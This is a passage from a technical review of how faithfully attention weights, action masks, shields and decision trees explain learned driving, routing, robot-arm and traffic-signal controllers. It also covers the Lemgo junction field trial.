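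All of these results come from PlanT 2.0, a network that learned by imitation from about 500,000 scenes in which a rule-based driver called PDM-Lite controlled the car. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the planner's strong attention to the vehicle ahead may come from PDM-Lite, which sets its speed based on that vehicle. A controller that learns from rewards has no driver to copy, and its attention may be more or less accurate. The algebra of weighted averages applies to both, so there is good reason to expect that attention weights won't match influence in reinforcement learning either. But that is an inference, and the percentages in the table can't be assumed to hold there.

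### Two studies that found agreement

Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) reported in *PlanT* that the attention weights in the first version of the planner could pick out the most relevant object in a scene, even a distant one, and did so more reliably than a comparable network without attention. They added in *Supplementary Material for PlanT* (2022) that the other network's relevance maps were also inconsistent from one moment to the next in dense traffic.

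At each moment, they took the object with the highest attention and let a separate rule-based driver control the car while reacting only to that object. Whether this driver avoided collisions was a measure of whether the weights point to something a driver needs to know about. Because the test did not remove objects from the planner's input, it doesn't measure whether PlanT's own plan depended on the chosen object. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments with weights as guides have the same gap. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also mention a later study that compared PlanT's attention with people's judgements of which objects were critical to safety, where agreement is evidence of plausibility.

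The other study, *Importance is in your attention*, did use removal. Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), working at the self-driving company Motional, tested a network that predicts where road users will go over the next eight seconds. In each of 2,000 samples from the driving dataset nuPlan, they removed the road user with the highest attention score and measured how far the self-driving car's predicted path moved. Across the samples, the correlation between the score and the movement was 0.48. It was 0.34 when they removed the second-ranked road user instead, and 0.21 for the third.

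Hazard and colleagues' score is the length of the attention vector, which combines an object's weight with its content. Because the score captures part of what raw weights leave out, a good result for it does not validate raw weights. The network only predicts the car's path. They used this prediction in place of the plan and left tests with a real planner to future work.

A correlation of 0.48 is modest. It corresponds to about 23% of the variation in a linear model, although the paper gives 13% in the same table. Most removals barely changed the path, but a few moved it by as much as 20 metres, and a handful of extreme cases can have a large effect on this kind of correlation. Because the comparison runs across scenes, it indicates that removing the top-ranked road user tends to matter more in scenes where its score is higher, but not that this road user matters most in its own scene. The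 paper would need to show the latter to conclude that its method ranks road users by their impact.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different measures, which could give different verdicts on the same network and attention weights. Suppose that the lorry has the highest attention weight in some scene, and that deleting it raises the planned speed by 1.5 m/s. By Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's definition, the lorry is irrelevant because the change is below the 2.0 m/s threshold, so its high weight is a false positive. In the original PlanT test, a driver who reacted only to the lorry might well avoid a collision, which would count as evidence for attention. In Hazard and colleagues' study, a high score together with a moderate change would probably add to the positive correlation.

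The two tests also used different scenes. The original PlanT considered only vehicles within 30 metres, ignored pedestrians and drove unusually slowly on a benchmark that Gerstenecker and colleagues describe as simple. PlanT 2.0 considers objects up to 100 metres ahead, so many more objects can receive attention. The later test agreed with the earlier one in simple scenes, with 98.3% recall on straight single-lane roads.

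The missed vehicles at junctions are harder to explain away, because exactly one object in each of those scenes changed the plan by more than the noise floor, and the method often highlighted a different one. Another cut-off might catch some of the missed objects, but it would also flag others. A designer could reasonably treat attention as a hint about the vehicle ahead on a plain road, but should not rely on it to identify the cause of a manoeuvre at a junction.

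### Attention and known causal links

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) designed the environment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* themselves, so unlike the researchers in the studies above, they knew in advance which variables affected which under each action. They also built in misleading correlations. They then trained a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. For each prediction, the model computes an attention weight for every variable, and a weight above a threshold counts as a causal link.

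| Method | Accuracy on known causal links |
|---|---|
| Attention alone | 90.0% |
| Statistical tests run separately for each action | 97.0% |
| Statistical tests first, then attention | 99.3% |

The statistical tests are independence tests of the kind Wan and colleagues use for causal discovery. Attention alone got one link in ten wrong, while attention combined with the tests got fewer than one in a hundred wrong. In a task based on the strategy game StarCraft II, attention alone also produced nonsensical explanations, such as that the number of supply depots grows naturally with time.

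The 90% accuracy may count correctly rejected links as well as correctly detected ones. If most pairs of variables have no link, a method can score highly by rejecting nearly everything. The experiment also concerns a model of how the environment works, not a policy's reasons for acting, so Yu and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about controllers.

### What removal tests miss

Deleting an object can create a scene unlike anything in training. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe a scenario in which a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car driven by the planner, PlanT 2.0. The planner learned to slow down before the vehicle moves, which is possible because the CARLA simulator arranges the parked vehicles in a recognisable pattern for this scenario. Deleting any one of them might break the pattern and stop the planner from braking, and a removal test would then mark a harmless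 parked car as relevant. When the researchers placed the planner's car less than 6 metres from the vehicle, closer than it would normally get before the vehicle pulled out, the planner set a target speed of 36 km/h and drove straight at it. That test exposed a real fault, but it doesn't explain why the planner slows down at ordinary distances.

A result also holds only for the state in which it was measured. In four scenarios, PlanT 2.0 had to wait for oncoming traffic before steering around an obstacle. When the researchers rotated the car in place by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal even though the oncoming traffic was still there. The rule-based driver that PlanT 2.0 imitates starts to turn only when the road is clear, so the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go. Removing an oncoming vehicle would probably change the plan only if the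 car had not yet turned.

A removal test can correctly identify an object as a cause of a planner's behavior without showing what about the object matters. When Gerstenecker and colleagues deleted the cones at a roadworks site but left the warning sign, PlanT 2.0 ignored the site and planned to drive into it, which identifies the cones as a cause. But when they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in the car's own lane. It had learned to react to cones whether or not they were in the way, and only moving them revealed this.

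Removing one object at a time can also miss causes when two objects are each enough to produce the same action. A car with both a lorry and a queue of stationary traffic ahead of it would keep braking if only one of them were removed, so the test would mark both as irrelevant and count high attention on the lorry as a false alarm. Some of the errors that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute to attention may be failures of the removal test. Removing pairs of objects would catch this case, but a scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

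The 2.0 m/s floor is over 7 km/h, so a cyclist who makes the car plan to go 6 km/h slower would count as irrelevant. A lower floor would admit more noise. Even with the floor at the 99th percentile of the changes caused by random reordering, at least one of 20 removals would pass by chance in about 18% of scenes if each independently disturbed the speed as much as a reordering does. Averaging the output over several orders before comparing would reduce the noise and allow a lower floor.

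A finding about one trained network may not apply to another trained in nearly the same way. Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 11 agents with each of eight algorithms on three Atari games, changing only incidental details such as the random seed. They took 30 states from one agent's play and edited each in dozens of ways, such as by removing an enemy or a shelter. They scored how similarly the other ten agents acted in each edited state. The score is 1 if all ten choose the same action, but an even split between two actions still scores 0.70.

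Agents with high game scores often disagreed with one another in the edited states. The best performers typically agreed less than mid-range agents, although agents trained with the Rainbow algorithm combined high scores with fairly consistent actions in Space Invaders. Some of the most consistent agents played poorly, and agents early in training sometimes agreed only because they kept choosing the same default action. Avery and colleagues warn that an explanation based on an intervention may therefore stop being true after retraining. For example, one agent might stop at an intersection because of a stop sign, while another from the same training process drives on.

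### Checking one claim about the invented car

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a lorry has broken down 60 metres ahead in its lane. The van and the motorcycle are in the left lane as before. The car brakes, and the display shows the highest attention weight on the lorry. The controller has no mask here, so removing a vehicle cannot change which actions are permitted. An engineer could check the explanation as follows.

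1. **Write down the claim and what would refute it.** The lorry has the highest weight, so the network has learned to recognise a stationary vehicle in its own lane, so the car brakes. The claim fails if the car brakes just as readily without the lorry, or with the lorry somewhere harmless.
2. **Choose the scenes before looking at the results.** The engineer draws 200 recorded scenes at random in which a stationary lorry ahead has the highest weight, whether or not the car braked. Including only the scenes with braking would repeat the flaw in Wan and colleagues' plots of lane changes.
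3. **Measure the noise.** In a controller like Leurent and Mercat's, the order of the vehicles makes no difference, so the engineer instead shifts positions and speeds by about as much as the sensors might be wrong. Say that this changes the probability of braking by less than 0.05 in 99% of cases.
4. **Remove each vehicle, then each pair,** and record the probability of every action. A vehicle may affect the lane change without affecting the braking.
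5. **Change the lorry without removing it,** using edits that could occur on a real road and don't affect the other vehicles.

The averages might come out like this:

| Scene | Prediction if the claim is true | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.90 |
| Lorry removed | much lower | 0.20 |
| Van removed | unchanged | 0.88 |
| Motorcycle removed | unchanged | 0.91 |
| Lorry and van removed | as low as without the lorry | 0.18 |
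| Stationary bus in the lorry's place | unchanged | 0.87 |
| Lorry driving at 25 m/s | much lower | 0.35 |
| Stationary lorry on the opposite carriageway | much lower | 0.84 |

The removals alone would have confirmed the explanation. The car does brake because of the lorry, and in this case the highest weight was on the right vehicle. But in the last row, the network also brakes for a stationary lorry that is not in its way, which refutes part of the claim. An engineer who relied on the display would have expected the car to drive past a breakdown on the other side of the road, but it would have braked hard with a van close behind.

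These numbers concern only the next action, so the engineer then runs whole scenarios with and without the lorry. Finally, the engineer retrains the controller with several other seeds and repeats the test on each version. If some versions brake for the lorry only when it is in their own lane, the fault is specific to certain trained networks, and the engineer has to repeat the test after every update.

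## How masks and explanations affect each other

The removal test on the invented car was simple because that controller had no mask. With a mask, removing the van could change the action because the network responded to the van's absence or because the rule against changing lane stopped applying. Attention weights cannot show which of these caused the change. A mask used in training also affects what the network learns about forbidden actions, which limits the explanations that anyone can later extract from it.

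### A driving controller with both

*Intersection decision making for autonomous vehicles based on improved PPO algorithm* (Guo, He and Ji, 2024) describes MSA-PPO, a controller that combines attention and masks to drive a car through junctions without signals, among human-driven vehicles. According to Delavari and colleagues, the car chooses from a fine grid of accelerations and steering values, and hard masks remove any action that would break the speed limit or make an illegal turn. A self-attention layer gives priority to the most influential vehicles. The controller learned within a few hundred episodes and beat several other algorithms on reward, success rate and average speed.

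Those comparisons test how well the whole controller drives. They can't show that the vehicles with high weights influenced its decisions. That would take a removal test, so "most influential" describes the layer's purpose rather than a finding. The scores also don't separate the mask's contribution from the attention layer's. The two masking rules concern speed and turning, so a car that obeys both can still hit another vehicle. Avoiding collisions is left to the learned policy.

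### Two answers to "why not change lane?"

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts the view that every why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. For example, someone who asks why a car took road A wants to know why it didn't take a different road. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lists seven forms of such questions, drawn from a user study, including why a program used one action rather than another in a given state.

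A passenger in the hypothetical car might ask why it accelerated instead of changing lane. Either the rule forbade the lane change, or the policy gave accelerating a higher logit. Suppose network A produces the logits from the earlier example, and network B is identical except that its last layer subtracts 4 from the lane-change logit.

| | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake | Change lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
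| Network A, logits before the mask | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Network A, probabilities before the mask | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Network B, logits before the mask | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Network B, probabilities before the mask | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Either network, probabilities after the mask | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

With the mask on, the two cars behave identically in this state. Without it, network A would probably pull out in front of the van, while network B would almost certainly stay in its lane. The two networks also have the same attention weights in every scene because they differ only after the attention layer.

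The weights provide just as little information about the rule. The mask gets the van's position directly from the sensors, so the van could have an attention weight of zero and still be the only reason the car stayed in its lane.

A removal test can mislead here too. Suppose network A ignores the van completely. Deleting the van lifts the mask's prohibition on changing lane, and the probability of that action jumps from 0 to 0.64. The van affected the controller's action only through the mask, so the jump doesn't show that the network has learned to respond to vans. To separate the mask's effect from the network's, an engineer has to compare the logits before the mask, with and without the van, and in this example those logits are the same.

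Simulating the lane change with the mask off might show the van hitting the car, which would justify the rule. But the result would be the same for both networks, so the simulation wouldn't distinguish them either.

### Recording the decision before and after the mask

The two answers are easy to separate if the program records the logits before the mask, the list of permitted actions and the action it took. This amounts to a few numbers per decision, and masking software often keeps the original logits in memory anyway. The record then supports one of four explanations:

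| | Lane change most probable before the mask | Another action most probable before the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change forbidden | The rule probably changed the decision | The rule applied but probably made no difference |
| Lane change permitted | The program sampled a less probable action by chance | The policy preferred something else |

Chance matters only for controllers that sample their actions. A controller that always takes the most probable action would have changed lanes in the lower left case.

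The total probability that the mask removes is 0.64 for network A and 0.03 for network B. Averaged over a long drive, this total measures how much the controller depends on its mask. A rise in the average after a software update would be a warning that the policy was assigning more probability to forbidden actions, even if the car's driving record stayed clean.

The record should also identify the rule behind each prohibition. The controller in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) combines three masks into one. A kinematic mask keeps acceleration and jerk within feasible ranges, a traffic-rule mask enforces the speed limit, and a safety mask keeps a safe distance from the car in front. If the program stored only the combined mask, an investigator could see that the car was not allowed to accelerate but not whether the reason was the speed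 limit or the car in front. Some masks serve purposes other than safety. Delavari and colleagues describe a traffic-signal controller with one mask that guarantees a safe order of phases and another that prevents erratic switching, for drivers' comfort. An engineer might reasonably relax the comfort mask but not the safety mask.

Some shields produce part of this record themselves. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which the policy gives the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Network A's list would start with changing lane and network B's with accelerating. Unlike the logits, the ranking doesn't show how strongly the policy favours one action over the next. In the simpler version, the policy proposes a single action and the shield replaces it with a safe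 default if necessary. The record from that version would show that the shield overruled a lane change, but not what the policy would have done instead.

### What a forbidden action's logit means

Network A's logit of 3 shows what the car would probably do without the mask, but not that the network has learned anything about pulling out in front of vans. If the network trained with a mask, the 3 comes entirely from what it learned in other states, such as ones where the left lane was clear. It is correct to say that the rule stopped a lane change the network would otherwise have made, but not that the network found the lane change worthwhile despite the van.

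In a network trained with penalties, by contrast, a low logit for a forbidden action may result from taking that action and losing reward during training. The same logit in two controllers' records can therefore have different meanings, so readers need to know how each controller was trained.

### Routing solvers with and without full masks

It is harder to explain what would have to change for a forbidden option to become possible. Afifi (2026) tested this in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, using networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. The networks add one customer at a time, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity, total distance and each customer's delivery hours. The task is logistics rather than physical control, so a bad choice costs money.

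The study compared six solvers, made by combining three encoders with two decoders. The encoders, which turn the problem into vectors, were a plain attention network, a graph network, and a graph network that activates different parts for different inputs. The decoders pick the next customer. The hard-mask decoder can select only customers that satisfy every constraint. The recourse decoder masks only customers it has already visited, so it can break the other constraints in training, but it loses reward when it does.

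Hard masks gave better routes. Averaged over 16 problem types, the routes cost 1.4% to 1.8% more than the best known solutions, compared with 2.8% to 2.9% more for the recourse solvers.

Afifi then searched for small changes that would alter a decision. Let Δ be the chosen customer's lead in logits over the best alternative. The search considers seven kinds of change, including a larger vehicle, a longer distance limit, a smaller order and a later closing time. For each one, it estimates the size of change needed to close the gap:

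δ = Δ / |∂Δ/∂x|

If the lead is 2 and falls by 0.1 for each extra unit of capacity, the estimated change is 20 units. The search discards implausibly large changes, adds 5% to each of the three smallest that remain, and reruns the decision with each one. A change counts as a "switch" if the alternative becomes the solver's choice, and as "make-feasible" if a forbidden alternative becomes allowed.

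The search found one or the other in 32% to 49% of decisions. It found make-feasible changes in 3% to 6% of decisions for the recourse solvers and in none for the hard-mask solvers. The rate for the hard-mask solvers stayed at zero even when Afifi let the search consider forbidden customers, which the mask normally hides. The best alternative was almost always a customer that was already permitted, so there was nothing to make feasible. Afifi attributes this to training, since these networks never learned to give forbidden customers meaningful scores.

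This explanation fits Zabounidis and colleagues' finding that masked networks represent valid and invalid states similarly. It also fits another of Afifi's measurements, of how well clusters of the encoder's vectors match the constraints when the clustering doesn't use them. With the plain graph encoder, the recourse version scored 0.67 and the hard-mask version 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. With the attention encoder, the scores were closer, at 0.50 and 0.48. The recourse decoder also receives running totals such as remaining capacity and spare time. Afifi doesn't describe these inputs for the hard-mask decoder, and if it lacks them, they may account for part of the difference between the two versions.

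The zero also comes from a limited search, which considers one alternative per decision, chosen by the network's scores, and makes only three attempts. The search might have found a change that worked if it had started from a forbidden customer that a dispatcher named.

When the mask comes from a known rule, engineers can calculate such a change without running the network. In the lane-change example with set-based prediction, the van could cover 36 metres more than the car over the mask's four-second prediction horizon. If we ignore the vehicles' lengths, the mask would therefore permit the lane change if the van were more than 36 metres behind instead of 30. Engineers could then run the network with the van 37 metres behind to check whether the car would change lane. This kind of explanation is still possible with a hard mask, but engineers have to derive it from the mask.

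Training without full masks is also harder to justify for a vehicle than for a delivery plan, because the controller has to make forbidden choices to learn from them. It could make those choices in a simulator and get a full mask before driving on the road. Yun and colleagues' drone stayed safe when they added its safety layer after training, though it followed its path less accurately. Afifi's solvers did not go through this sequence, so it is unknown whether the richer explanations would remain after a full mask was added, or how much performance would drop.

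### Equal test scores, different causes

Afifi also used three saliency methods to examine which inputs drove each choice: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the activity of the network's units on the real input and on a reference input.

A deletion test found almost no difference between the explanation methods. Disturbing the customer that a method ranked highest changed the decision about half the time, and the methods' average rates were within 0.02 of each other. But the methods gave the most weight to different features. For the attention encoder, the gradient method assigned about 60% of the importance to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned more than 40% to time windows, its largest share. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to a mixed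 category that includes the decoder's running totals. Depending on the method, a dispatcher who asked why a van was going to a particular customer next could be told it was because of the load or the opening hours, and the deletion test would support both answers about equally.

One likely reason is that the test works on whole customers. Two methods can agree that customer 17 mattered but disagree about whether the order size or the delivery time was responsible. Disturbing customer 17 changes both, so an engineer would have to change one at a time to find out.

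Afifi ran the same test on copies of the networks with random weights. These copies have learned nothing, so an explanation method that scores equally well on them is not detecting anything the trained networks learned.

| Encoder | Decisions changed, trained | Decisions changed, random weights | Drop in log-probability, trained | Drop in log-probability, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 6.18 | 0.01 |
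| Graph | 49% | 12% | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with specialised parts | 47% | 14% | 7.28 | −0.40 |

All three encoders pass, the attention encoder by the smallest margin, and Afifi concludes that part of its saliency comes from the architecture rather than from training. The last two columns suggest a milder reading. In the random attention network, disturbing the top customer barely changed the probability of the original choice, so many of its choices were probably near ties that any disturbance could change. Measured by the change in that probability, the trained attention network is as clearly separated from its random copy as the other two are from theirs.

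Retraining was a bigger problem. Across copies of the same solver trained from different seeds, the explanations matched on the top customer only about half the time and on the best alternative about 51% of the time. They matched on the most important type of constraint 81% to 99% of the time for the hard-mask solvers, but only about 63% for the graph-based recourse solvers. Training without full masks allowed more kinds of explanation but made the simplest one less repeatable.

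Logs should record the scores that enter softmax, because raw logits can make a decision look closer than it was. In the same study, the chosen customer led the best permitted alternative by about 2 logits on average, and Afifi calls many of these decisions close. But the lead in log-probability was between 8.5 and 9.9. The two leads would be equal if the logits entered softmax unchanged, so the solvers probably rescale them first. A lead of 2 makes the chosen customer about 7 times as probable as the alternative, while a lead of 9 makes it about 8,000 times as probable.

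### Explaining the rule with decision trees

A log can show that a shield blocked the lane change, but the shield itself may be a table with hundreds of thousands of entries. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with small decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the situation. They start from the risk of each action, which the shield already has to compute, and grade every state:

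- **Safe:** every action is within the permitted risk.
- **Critical:** some actions are within it and some are not.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds it, but nothing has gone wrong yet.
- **Unsafe:** the system has already broken the rule.

The hypothetical car approaches the broken-down lorry at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. Ignoring lane changes, its state is safe at 100 metres. At 42 metres the state is critical, because only braking can still prevent a collision. At 38 metres it is dangerous, because the car can no longer stop in time.

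The explanation has three levels. A top-level tree, computed in advance, shows why the current state has its grade. A local tree covers the states that reach the same end point in the top-level tree and shows which actions the shield permits there. If someone asks about a particular forbidden action, the program lists the most probable ways it leads to a violation, assuming that the controller takes the safest available action at every later step. It stops when their combined probability exceeds the permitted risk.

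In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The top-level tree rates the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The local tree permits only braking because the distance is under 5 metres, and shows that the vehicle could keep its current speed if the distance were above 5. The third level shows that keeping speed would take the vehicle to position 5, from which even braking leads to a collision within two steps. In a test on a slippery grid, the listed routes from one forbidden move into a hole had a combined probability of 8%, above the permitted risk of 7.5%.

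Rieder and colleagues measured the trees on a simulated motorway, with a shield that keeps the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles:

| Motorway | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one tree for everything | Nodes in the top-level tree | Average nodes in a local tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speeds | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
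| Three lanes, fixed speeds | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Splitting the explanation into levels helped most when the car could change speed. For an aircraft steering along a taxiway, top-level trees of 21 and 33 nodes and local trees averaging 5 or 6 nodes replaced tables of about 1,100 entries.

The averages don't show some large trees, such as one local tree with 81 nodes in the two-lane version with variable speed, where the rest were small. The trees also stay small partly because people supplied useful questions, such as how much distance would remain if the car braked now. On the three-lane road with variable speed, a question for certain special cases would have shrunk the top-level tree drastically, but writing it requires detailed knowledge of the problem. Node counts are only an indirect measure of clarity, and Rieder and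 colleagues leave a user study to future work.

Unlike an attention map, the top-level tree is faithful to the shield by construction, because the learning procedure continues until the tree grades every state in the model correctly. Its accuracy about the road, however, depends on the model. The researchers saw a few crashes while training with the shield on the three-lane road with variable speed, because their model did not match the simulator exactly. In such a case, the tree would correctly explain why the shield permitted an action that led to a crash.

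Building a local tree took between one and four seconds on average on a laptop. That is too slow for a car that decides every 0.2 seconds, but fast enough for an investigator working afterwards. The trees explain only which actions the shield allowed. If the shield had allowed both accelerating and changing lane, the tree would not show why the policy chose to accelerate, and an investigator would still need the logits.

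### Using attention to decide what to avoid

Attention can also be an input to the safety rule. Park, Zhang and colleagues (*Your Model Already Knows*, 2026) built a filter for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A filter that kept the arm away from every object would stop it from picking anything up, so the filter has to distinguish the target from other objects. They found that a few of the model's attention heads reliably concentrated on the object the arm was about to approach, and they needed only four trial runs to choose the best head.

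At each step, the filter adds up that head's recent attention to each object and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. It then makes the smallest change to the proposed movement that keeps the gripper clear of obstacles, or stops the arm if no such change exists.

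They tested this in simulation on four groups of tasks. The comparison filter took the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. These are the average shares of runs with a collision:

| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Guided by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
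| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The attention-guided filter did slightly worse than its competitor with still obstacles and far better with moving ones. The result with moving obstacles doesn't show how much the attention head contributed, because the attention-guided filter also tracks where objects are and its competitor does not. A fairer comparison would give both filters the same tracking and give one of them the true target. The results with still obstacles are more informative about attention, since the attention-guided filter came fairly close to one that had been given the obstacle's exact position.

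The head's attention also predicted whether the arm would succeed. The researchers tested this in 80 runs where they recorded the attention but didn't use it. In 89% of pairings of a successful run with a failed one, the successful run had more early attention on the target. For attention to the place where the object was to go, which didn't matter yet, the figure was 55%, close to chance.

For the filter to work, the attention weights must point to the object that the arm is about to approach, which anyone can check by watching where the arm goes. The weights don't have to be a faithful explanation, so the head could be a good indicator even if it had no effect on the movement. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's test was stricter because it required the weights to identify the objects that changed the plan.

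Park and colleagues describe the filter as a practical safety margin, not a formal guarantee against collisions. It protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something, and tracking errors can also cause collisions. The filter also depends on the policy it is meant to check. An ordinary mask reads the van's position from the sensors regardless of the network's attention, but this filter uses that attention to select an object to remove from the list of obstacles. If the head gives clearly more weight to the wrong object, the filter stops treating that object as an obstacle, possibly while the arm is moving towards it by mistake.

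## Field trials and deployed systems

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulators and games, but learned controllers have run real traffic equipment at a junction in Lemgo, Germany, and along a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. Both teams developed action masks. Neither team describes an attention layer in its controller, so these cases provide evidence on whether a controller obeys its rules, but not on whether attention weights explain its decisions.

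### Signal phases as actions in Lemgo

The Lemgo project ran from early 2020 to August 2022. Müller, Rangras and colleagues built a simulation of one junction in Lemgo, with a separate signal-logic unit that enforced the legal and safety requirements (*Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, 2021). Müller and Sabatelli then moved those requirements into an action mask (*Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

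Their controller doesn't switch individual lights. Each of its eight actions selects a phase, which is a fixed combination of signals for the whole junction:

| Phase | Vehicles with green | Pedestrians with green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | from west and east | north and south |
| 3 | from west and east | none |
| 4 | from west | none |
| 5 | from west, with priority for left turns | none |
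| 6 | from north and south | west and east |
| 7 | from north and south | none |
| 8 | from north | none |

No phase gives green to two streams of traffic that cross unless one must give way to the other, as when a driver turns left across oncoming cars. The controller therefore cannot turn every light green, whatever the network has learned.

The remaining danger is in the switch from one phase to another. If phase 3 changed directly to phase 7, cars from the west could still be in the middle of the junction when cars from the north set off. Müller and Sabatelli draw the permitted switches as a graph, with an arrow from each phase to every phase that may follow it. For each arrow, a function checks whether the controller may make that switch now, given the sequence of phases so far and how long each one lasted. The mask permits a phase only if such an arrow leads to it. The rules include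 the following:

- Phase 2 must last at least 10 seconds before phase 3 can follow, so that pedestrians have time to cross.
- Between phases 3 and 7, the junction must stay in phase 1, with every light red, for more than six seconds.
- Once a phase reaches its maximum duration, the controller has to leave it.

Traffic engineers calculate the clearing times from the speed limit, the types of road user and the shape of the junction. The mask uses only the record of phases and their durations, so a faulty camera can't corrupt it. The mask in the car example, by contrast, depends on a sensor to locate the van. But the traffic-light mask can't hold the lights for a pedestrian who needs 15 seconds to cross or for a lorry that has stalled in the middle.

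Another set of rules deals with drivers' expectations. Suppose the traffic from the west and east has cleared, and the controller switches from phase 3 to all red so that it can let the north and south go. If more cars arrive from the west during the six-second wait, the controller may earn more reward by returning to phase 3. Drivers in the west would then see their light turn red and then green again while the others keep waiting. This is safe but irritating, and Müller and Sabatelli cite research that links stress to worse driving. They hand-wrote rules against such sequences and permit a phase only if both these rules and the safety rules allow it. Combining masks this way can leave no available action, as Stappert and colleagues warned, but in this example the controller can stay at all red until the north and south may go.

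### What the masks changed in simulation

Müller and Sabatelli compared the masks with the older safety layer, which overruled an illegal request by keeping the current phase or, if its time was up, moving to the next one. They trained five copies of each controller and ran each copy ten times in a simulated afternoon rush hour. The travel and waiting times below are averages over the best three copies of each controller, as in the paper:

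| Measure | Safety layer | Safety mask | Safety and driver rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, best three copies | −749 | −707 | −750 |
| Reward, all five copies | −963 | −721 | −757 |
| Average time to cross the junction | 53.1 s | 50.5 s | 51.4 s |
| Longest wait for pedestrians | 14.1 s | 18.7 s | 14.8 s |

Averaging only the best three copies hides the masks' main advantage. Two of the five copies with the safety layer got stuck in a poor strategy during training, while none of the ten masked copies did. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because if chance alone had picked two of the 15 copies to fail, both would have come from the safety-layer group about one time in ten. The safety mask also reduced the training that most copies needed to reach a good level, from about 4.3 million steps to 2.4 million.

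All three designs enforce the same safety requirements, so the comparison concerns learning and traffic flow. The design with the safety mask earned a higher reward partly by making pedestrians wait longer. Their longest wait rose by a third, which the mask did not prevent because it guarantees only that crossings are safe. The reward function gave pedestrians' waiting time a quarter of the weight it gave vehicles', so a controller that learns to maximize the reward better also favors vehicles more.

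Adding the rules for drivers lowered the reward from −707 to −750. Müller and Sabatelli attribute this to restricting the controller too much. But the reward doesn't measure drivers' stress, so it could show only the drawbacks of those rules and none of the benefit.

### The live trial

Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, the research institute behind the project, announced in a September 2022 press release, *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht*, that reinforcement learning had controlled the lights at a real junction for the first time anywhere. Müller and Sabatelli (2023) wrote in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* that no such system "has been deployed in practice". They most likely didn't count a short trial as deployment.

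Müller (2024), in the slides *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* on the project's field experience, reports nine comparisons between the learned controller and the conventional one, each lasting from one to several hours. The team chose periods with similar traffic volumes, all medium or heavy. With the learned controller, vehicles took about 10% less time on average to pass through the area the cameras covered. Because the cameras can't see queues beyond that area, the team also checked Google's data on vehicle movements for 300 metres in each direction and again found shorter travel times.

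This is reasonable evidence that the controller worked, but nine periods that the researchers chose themselves are too few to estimate the size of the benefit precisely. The project's figures for reductions in emissions (10% to 20%) and stops per vehicle (up to 20%) come from simulation.

The learned controller controlled the lights only indirectly. A computer in the roadside cabinet sent phase requests to the existing signal controller, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *KI4LSA Künstliche Intelligenz für Lichtsignalanlagen* (2023), a white paper on transferring the system to other towns. The white paper requires any such signal controller to keep its safety logic separate from the part that receives the requests, and requires that logic to cover every safety rule and guideline. The trial was therefore a pilot supervised by conventional equipment.

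It is less clear whether the action mask was also running. Müller and Sabatelli argued in 2022 that the mask made a separate safety layer unnecessary, so that requests could go straight to the part of the system that sets the signal colours. Müller's slides describe the safety layer as "downstream and/or integrated", which fits either arrangement. Müller's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning*, presents the deeper integration mainly as a way to train faster and perform better. Since the existing controller had its own safety logic, a trial without violations would provide very little evidence about the mask.

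### What kept the project to one junction

The team planned to equip ten junctions but equipped only one because installation took so much work. The foundations of the signal masts left no way to run new data cables, so the cameras needed a radio link. The 60 GHz link had outages, and the team found 5 GHz more stable. A traffic simulation would not have revealed any of these problems.

Fraunhofer IOSB-INA also expects that every junction will need its own trained network, because so much depends on the layout. The project talked to five towns about possible transfers. None had in-house AI expertise, and four used signal controllers from other manufacturers, which the team had not tested. The towns and most of the approving authorities were not ready to assess a learned controller. The project explained the system to them in workshops, which covered how it works and what keeps it safe but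 not individual decisions.

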